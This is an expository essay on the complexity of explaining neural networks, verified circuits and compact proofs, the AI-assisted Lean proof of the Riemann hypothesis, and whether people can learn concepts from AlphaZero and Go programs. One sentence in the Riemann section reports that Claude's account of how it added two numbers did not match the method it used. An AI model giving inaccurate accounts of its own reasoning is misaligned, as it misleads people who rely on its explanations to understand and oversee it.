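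Barceló and colleagues compared linear models and multilayer networks with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate paths can rejoin. The table gives the difficulty of answering each question and of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
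| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one, but "no" is the answer that is quick to confirm. A single setting of the other inputs that changes the model's answer is enough to refute a proposed sufficient reason, while confirming the reason requires ruling out every such setting. Finding the smallest sufficient reason combines this kind of check with a search for the right inputs, which makes it Σ₂ᵖ-complete and probably harder. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one, and theorists believe they are even harder.

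Multilayer networks are hard to analyze because their units can imitate logic gates. For example, a unit that replaces negative totals with zero can compute 1 − x, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it works as "not". A unit of the same kind that adds n inputs and subtracts n − 1 gives 1 only if all the inputs are 1, so it works as "and". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and questions about the network become as hard as questions about formulas.

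These results mostly support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models. Whether trees or linear models are easier to explain depends on the question asked. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, which people can run by hand. But anyone who has just run a tree already has a sufficient reason, though not necessarily the smallest, in the answers along the path they followed.

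Barceló and colleagues also compared deep and shallow networks using a finer measure of difficulty. If a further unproved assumption holds and the weights have few enough digits, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

### Typical inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the other inputs, including nonsensical ones. If a model distinguishes pictures of 0 from pictures of 1, a few pixels might be enough to determine its output for every real digit, but not for a picture that is partly a cat. People usually want an explanation that covers only realistic cases.

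Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that explaining a model only on realistic inputs can be harder than explaining it on all inputs. People typically train a second model to detect realistic inputs, and it may be much more complicated than the model they want to explain. If a decision tree classifies the digits, a computer can find in polynomial time a sufficient reason that would no longer be sufficient if any pixel were dropped. The same task becomes NP-hard when a neural network decides which pictures are realistic.

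### Finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied explanations of what happens inside a network. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the network's answer with all the other neurons switched off. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a multilayer network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for one particular input. If the circuit has to work for every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

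The search remains hard even when restricted to shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation, under standard assumptions. For example, no fast algorithm can always find a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons.

A less ambitious goal is much easier. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that is known to be essential to it. A computer can find one as follows:

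1. List the neurons in any order. The whole list gives the right answer, and an empty list normally doesn't.
2. Keep only the first half of the list and test whether it gives the right answer.
3. If it does, try a shorter list, and if it doesn't, try a longer one, halving the range each time.
4. Stop at a list that works but fails without its last neuron.

For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The last neuron is certainly essential to the circuit, but hundreds of the others may be useless.

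Many researchers instead remove one part at a time and leave it out if the network's behaviour hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how this can fail. In a simplified version of their example, a network has two inputs, a and b, and combines the outputs of three parts with XOR. One part outputs b and the other two each output a. The two copies of a cancel, so the network outputs b. Removing any single part changes the output, so the search keeps all three, although the part that outputs b would be enough by itself.

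Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic circuit-finding. The usual methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The resulting circuits reproduce some of the network's behaviour but contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### What worst-case hardness implies

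If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can find the smallest change or the smallest circuit in every network. This limit applies to people and to any AI system, however capable. But "every network" includes networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, and training may never produce anything like them. Complexity classes also don't measure the difficulty of a single case, such as one particular network.

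The evidence about trained networks is mixed. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the failures of existing methods are evidence against this. Hadad and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits using a method with an NP-complete step that existing software often handles well in practice. They tested the method only on small image classifiers.

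Most of the hardness results are about the smallest explanation, which people seldom need, since a circuit with twelve parts is nearly as useful as one with ten. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by "interpretable".

Even a polynomial-time method may take too long to find an explanation in practice. One of the algorithms that Hadad and colleagues describe may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of parts. If each weight counts as a part, a model with 7 billion weights could need about 5 × 10¹⁹ tests, each requiring at least one run of the model.

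### Proving that a circuit is right

A circuit that matches the network on a few examples may fail on inputs that are only slightly different. Hadad and colleagues therefore connected each proposed circuit to a copy of the full network, so both received the same input. A program called a verifier then tried to prove that their outputs stayed close for every input within a small range. The team compared circuits that passed with circuits chosen by testing examples.

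| Images | Time to find a circuit by testing examples | Share of those circuits that held throughout the range | Time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

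The proven circuits took a computer roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find, but they were on average only 2% to 26% larger, so a person studying one had slightly more to read. Verifiers can't yet produce these proofs for the largest models, and the guarantee covers only inputs close to the chosen examples.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network means that less computation is needed to prove that it works. They trained 151 small transformers to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of lists.

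The obvious proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. This requires no understanding but soon becomes impossible for longer lists, because each extra number multiplies the possibilities by 64.

The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number. A network divides its attention among the numbers in the list, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one lower. In the list 10, 20, 30, 31, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention and the 30 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest one.

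This made shorter proofs possible. Because attention takes a weighted average, the result for a list of four different numbers lies between the results for certain simpler lists. If the network is right on all of those simpler lists, it must be right on the original too. A computer therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof treats many smaller numbers as a group, which is possible because attention depends mainly on a number's size.

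| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Time by hand at ten seconds an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 45 million years |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | 11 years |
| Also group the smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% | 8 months |

The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row, but the guarantee falls because a strict proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves out.

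Better understanding of the network sometimes improved the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose y is between 0 and 10. Adding the lowest value of y to the lowest value of 10 − y gives 0, although the sum of y and 10 − y is always 10. Gross and colleagues knew which quantities in the network depended mainly on the same number, so they combined those quantities before looking for the lowest values. This raised the guarantee for the shortest proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

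They also found that the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten tended to be about parts of the network they didn't understand. For example, they knew that the network copied numbers but not exactly how its weights did it, so the computer had to multiply out all the weights involved.

They tried 102 kinds of proof, and shorter ones generally left fewer features of the network unexplained. This supports the idea that a proof's length can measure how well people understand a network, though only for a one-layer network and a very simple task.

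Small errors are a serious obstacle to proving explanations of larger networks. If an explanation ignores 100 effects of size 0.01 that push in random directions, they usually add up to about 0.1. A strict proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would give a total of 1. In one case, the worst-case error that Gross and colleagues had to assume was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel out. If so, an explanation could be good enough for people to use even if it has no short proof.

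### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics has the clearest example of a result that people have checked but don't yet understand. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

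On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A four-page note came with it, but no paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

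1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two separate programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
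4. **The proof is valid.** Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

People had to read only the statement and its definitions, not the 17 million lines. They also had to trust the checkers, which are tiny by comparison.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein also checked this proof, and six different checkers accepted it.

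Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the original and 26 days to read the short version. Sernau and colleagues also produced a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, which would take 104 days. Understanding a line usually takes longer than ten seconds, so all three times are probably low estimates. The readable edition is four times as long as the short version, so making a proof shorter doesn't always make it easier to follow.

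The proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days, so its original length was a poor guide to how long it had to be. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had made little effort to keep it short and wrote afterwards, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

### What people know about the proof so far

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People do have an outline in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three sentences. Nearly all the difficulty is in an estimate that limits certain sums over the prime numbers. Two well-understood steps lead from that estimate to the hypothesis.

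Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of several AI systems. It reduces the difficult estimate to thirteen statements in the language of ordinary number theory, but proves none of them outright. Mathematicians can therefore follow the argument from the estimate to the hypothesis, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the estimate itself.

A readable argument can still be wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Another mathematician posted it on the same day as Alpöge's, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's proof.

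Torres also mentions a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof, which a computer had checked, did not correspond to the written proof that came with it. Similarly, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it had used.

### A short proof that some logics don't allow

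The length of a proof also depends on the logic it uses, much as a description of parity is short in one language and enormous in another. The logician George Boolos published an extreme example in 1987 and called it "a curious inference". It uses a function f of two whole numbers, which follows these rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

This function grows about as fast as the Ackermann function. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below. For example, f(3, 4) is 65,536.

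Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has the property, the next number has it too. Then f(5, 5) has the property. Most people accept this at once, since the property passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on.

First-order logic allows claims about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. One way to prove the conclusion is to start at 1 and go up one number at a time until reaching f(5, 5). Boolos showed that every first-order proof of it from these premises is too long to write down, because it needs at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 2s.

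In second-order logic, which also allows claims about all properties, the proof takes about a page. Call a number "reachable" if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from one number to the next. It isn't hard to show that if n and x are reachable, so is f(n, x). The number 5 is reachable, so f(5, 5) is too, and therefore has the property in question.

Both logics can express the premises and the conclusion, so they differ here only in the length of the proof. A student could check the second-order proof in an afternoon, but no computer, however fast, could finish checking a proof that used only Boolos's premises and first-order rules. Lean's logic allows the short proof, and so does first-order logic with added axioms about sets. The right concept can therefore save more work than any increase in computer speed.

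### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

Long before 2026, mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a traditional proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and follow all of it. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-colour proof. He concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly on experimental evidence, the successful run of a computer program.

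Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations also depend on trust, because the reader has to believe that nobody made a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in which a computer checked the whole argument, including the parts people had written.

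The replies are persuasive about whether to believe a theorem. Someone who spent 16 years reading 17 million lines would almost certainly miss some mistakes, while several independent checkers are very unlikely to share a fault. People have more reason to trust the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis than to trust many proofs that experts have read in full.

But Tymoczko was right that such a proof lacks something. Checking it establishes that the theorem is true without showing people why, and they need to know why to see which assumptions matter or to adapt the argument to another problem. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", so that a result is eventually "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise hope mathematicians will now explain the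 new ideas.

People can still use a theorem without knowing why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be correct only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers the form the test needs, so programmers can now rely on the test without reading the Lean proof.

A guarantee about a neural network is useful in the same limited way. Someone who knows only that a network finds the largest of four numbers at least 95% of the time can decide whether that is good enough for their purpose, but can't predict what would happen if an engineer reversed the network's attention so that it favoured small numbers. Someone who knows how the network works would expect it to give the smallest number.

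## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts instead of simulating them

An experienced chess player sees at a glance that a king is in danger, while a beginner has to check each enemy piece in turn. People could use a machine's representations in either way. Like the beginner, they could consciously follow its rules step by step, but this would take centuries per token even for a small language model. Or they could practise on examples until they gave similar answers quickly, without noticing the steps in between.

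Someone who learns a machine's concept from examples finds their own way of computing roughly the same thing, without copying the machine's arithmetic, much as a child learns to recognise dogs by seeing them. The learner may be unable to state the rule, but their method can be fast enough to use.

### Chess chunks and imaginary beads

Chase and Simon (1973) studied how well chess players could rebuild a position from memory. Masters could remember 20 or more pieces, although their short-term memory held only about five items. When the researchers placed the same number of pieces at random, masters did no better than weaker players. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single items.

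That last result was slightly overstated. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from many fields and found that experts keep some advantage even with random material. This still fits the theory, because a few small chunks turn up in a random arrangement by chance.

Practice therefore gives people better chunks without giving them a larger short-term memory. By a common estimate, a chess master has stored about 50,000 chunks. Researchers have identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, 240 times as many. Chunks and features are different kinds of things, but the comparison suggests that nobody could learn all of a large model's features through practice.

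Some people have also trained themselves to calculate in an unfamiliar format. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each, so 7 is the five-bead and two one-beads. Users of "mental abacus" practise on a real abacus, then picture one and move the imaginary beads. Experts can calculate quickly even while talking.

Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested the method at a school in Vadodara, India. They randomly assigned 204 children aged five to seven to three extra hours a week of either abacus training or ordinary mathematics. After three years, the abacus group was ahead in arithmetic by 0.6 standard deviations, so the average abacus student did better than roughly 73% of the other group. Their lead on three other mathematics tests was much smaller. The abacus group also started slightly ahead,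 by chance, on two of the four tests, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The mental abacus training didn't produce a lasting improvement in the children's working memory. Those who began with stronger spatial memory benefited most, while those with weaker spatial memory did about as well as they would have with ordinary lessons. Even practised users seem able to picture only three or four abacus columns at a time. Shorter training may not help at all, since Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues (2018) found no significant advantage in calculation in *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction*.

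Even with this kind of fluency, people can't work through a language model's whole calculation in a practical amount of time. Someone who did ten operations a second without stopping would need 44 years to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. People might instead learn patterns in what a machine does, as chess players learn patterns on the board.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

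Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this directly. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They found the concepts as follows:

1. **Choose positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the system, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
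2. **Compare plans.** AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded the network's internal quantities at each step of the continuation it chose and of continuations it rejected.
3. **Find a concept.** They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v. Multiplying each internal quantity by the matching number in v and adding up the products gives a score. A computer looked for a v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that scored the chosen plan at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, it looked for scores at least as low.
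4. **Test whether another AI can learn it.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others.
5. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a concept only if they could rebuild v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both.

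The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
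|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Chess players know how to provoke a weakness, but they don't usually combine this with a long-term queen sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

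The players solved the final puzzles themselves, so if they had learned the concepts, they could use them without the machine. But the main article doesn't describe a control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations. Some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that last possibility but think it less likely because these players already look for such moves routinely.

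The sample is also very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article gives a standard error of 0.12, but results this uneven across 13 concepts imply one of at least 0.3. The experiment makes it plausible that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples, but also shows that this is hard, since they still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

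### Go players after AlphaGo

There is far more data on Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a later Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

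Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the move that first made a game different from every earlier recorded game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 points worse, even though other moves had also improved.

Professionals could have got these results by memorising the program's favourite moves. Shin and colleagues found several signs that they had learned more than that:

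- Moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60% of the total, also got better.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before.
- Players responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended moves.

Better play after 2016 might still have had another cause. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of the nearest thing to a control group, Go players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the South Korean army. They didn't improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The review also reports that younger professionals gained considerably more than older ones, and that the overall improvement levelled off in less than two years.

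Seeing a program's reasoning may also help people learn from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that Go players seem to make better decisions after observing an AI's reasoning process, meaning which continuations it considered and how it rated them. The grandmasters in the chess experiment also saw whole plans, but they couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero, which Schut and colleagues suggest allowing in future.

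### Passing on what a machine found

People can also teach each other what they have learned from a machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment with a problem whose best strategy people rarely discovered on their own. A learning program found it after extensive training. The researchers then set up 15 populations. The first generation in each included both machines and people, and later generations learned by watching earlier players.

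In the first generation of learners, 90% of the players chose to watch a machine. In nine of the 15 populations, people in every later generation learned the best strategy, although they could no longer watch a machine. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

A strategy that people would almost never find can be easy to copy once somebody demonstrates it. But in six of the populations, at least one generation failed to learn the strategy, and the task was much simpler than chess or Go.

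### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the positions for a given concept had in common. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for concepts like these. Without words like "fork" and "pin", chess players would have to describe the same patterns at length each time. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can describe anything in the words they already have, but argue that someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would communicate badly and couldn't form words like "houseboat".

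A new word might also stop people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a concept its own label, as a reminder that it may differ from human ideas of sentiment in unknown ways.

The researchers also added new words to Google's language model Gemma, which stores each word as a list of numbers. For each new word, they added a list and trained it so that prompts containing the word led to the kind of answer they wanted. They left all the other weights unchanged, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever a prompt didn't use the word.

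One new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always gave 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the prompt, it needed far fewer guesses. Here, though, people were teaching the machine a human concept.

Another word went in the opposite direction and stood for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good answer. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, the model refused to give one, which fitted its ratings because it often gave refusals its lowest scores. But the effect was modest. On average, Gemma rated its "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

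In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain new words themselves. They checked each explanation by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether it produced the same behaviour as the new word. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to the new word but that affect the model in a similar way. An explanation can therefore pass this check and still mean nothing to a human reader. To find out whether people understand an explanation, researchers would have to ask them to use it to predict the model's behaviour.

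### Reasons to expect shared concepts

How hard it is for people to learn a machine's concepts depends on how much those concepts differ from their own. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "natural abstraction hypothesis" for the view that capable learners will mostly arrive at the same concepts. He argues that a few summaries of any part of the world carry nearly all the information that matters elsewhere, as temperature and pressure do for a gas, so very different minds should end up using them. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If this is true of human brains too, translating concepts between people and machines should be fairly easy.

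Recent evidence from Go offers some support. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually quickly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no major new family of openings appeared. Beheim suggests that human and machine play had converged. But the main analysis covers only the first two moves of each game, and Shin and colleagues found improvements much later in the game.

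People also seem to have been moving towards the machines' style of play before the machines existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compared 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which learned mainly by playing against itself. The later the game, the more often the program chose the same move as the human player. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, probably because people had begun to copy such programs, but copying can't explain the earlier rise.

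The networks themselves also contain familiar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal quantities, although it had never seen a human game. Because the researchers were looking for these particular concepts, the result doesn't show how many others AlphaZero has.

The best objection to expecting convergence is that these trends may not continue. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap between human and machine concepts could seem to shrink while machines were approaching human ability, but they expect it to widen as machines surpass people. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, which would be surprising if the model represented the prompt as people do.

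In testing their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues found that the similarity between image and text models rose with ability but was still far below the maximum. Their comparisons were also between networks, which could resemble each other because they share a design and a training method that brains don't.

### Reasons to expect costlier concepts

On the opposite view, machines with more memory and speed will tend to use concepts that take people many steps to apply. The clearest reason to think so is the experiment by Finzi and colleagues on Rule 54, in which networks with more computing power probably switched from recognising moving patterns to applying the exact rule repeatedly. That rule is easy to state but takes far more steps to use. A machine might similarly learn a concept that people could understand immediately but never have time to apply.

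Schut and colleagues found signs of a difference between AlphaZero's chess and that of grandmasters. They counted the independent dimensions that AlphaZero's network used to represent games played by each. In one late layer, it used 8,269 for its own games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. That is only about 5% more, and the counts don't show how much the two sets of dimensions overlap or how important the extra ones are.

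In particle physics, top quarks decay almost immediately, so physicists traditionally recognise them by looking for known signs among the particles left behind. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, reports that neural networks trained on simulated data recognise top quarks significantly better. People can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but the network always outperforms them. Schwartz expects this gap to grow. He suggests that machines may come to use concepts even more powerful than symmetry, which physicists rely on heavily, and that people may never understand those concepts.

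However, a gap in performance is weak evidence that a network has concepts people can't learn. The network might do better because it makes thousands of small corrections to familiar ideas. A physicist could learn any one of them, though learning them all would be tedious. Deutsch would go further and say that people can learn any explanation. In Go, machines found ideas that people had missed for centuries, and professionals partly learned them within a few years.

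Each view may be right about different concepts. In chess and Go, people and machines seem to share many basic ideas, perhaps because the rules make those ideas useful to any strong player. The machines' advantage must come from something else, such as faster search or concepts that people lack. A large overlap in basic ideas is weak evidence of how hard those concepts are for people to learn.

### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

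The experiments don't show how much of a machine's knowledge people could learn, because researchers mostly taught concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. In the chess study, a concept had to appear as a simple list of numbers in one of two layers of AlphaZero's network, and another AI had to be able to learn it from examples. The pupils, who succeeded on eight of 13 such concepts, were also among the best players in the world.

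The teachability step also doesn't show that people can't learn the 97.6% of candidates it removed. Schut and colleagues link that figure to their choice of student, which had to be bad at the concept before training. They also say that many of the original candidates were already known to people or applied to only one position. The student was itself a version of AlphaZero, so it might have learned concepts that people can't, or failed to learn some that people could.

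Evidence from Go has a similar gap, because Shin and colleagues could measure how much professionals improved but not which of the programs' ideas those players had tried and failed to learn. Early studies of mental abacus also had a selection problem, because the children in them had often chosen to learn the technique. When researchers assigned children to learn it at random, many gained no more than they would have from ordinary lessons.

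In a fairer test, researchers would draw concepts at random from all those a network uses, including those that failed the filters, and try to teach them to people of different skill levels. A control group would practise on ordinary positions for the same length of time. The researchers could then estimate what share of the network's concepts people can learn and how many hours each takes.
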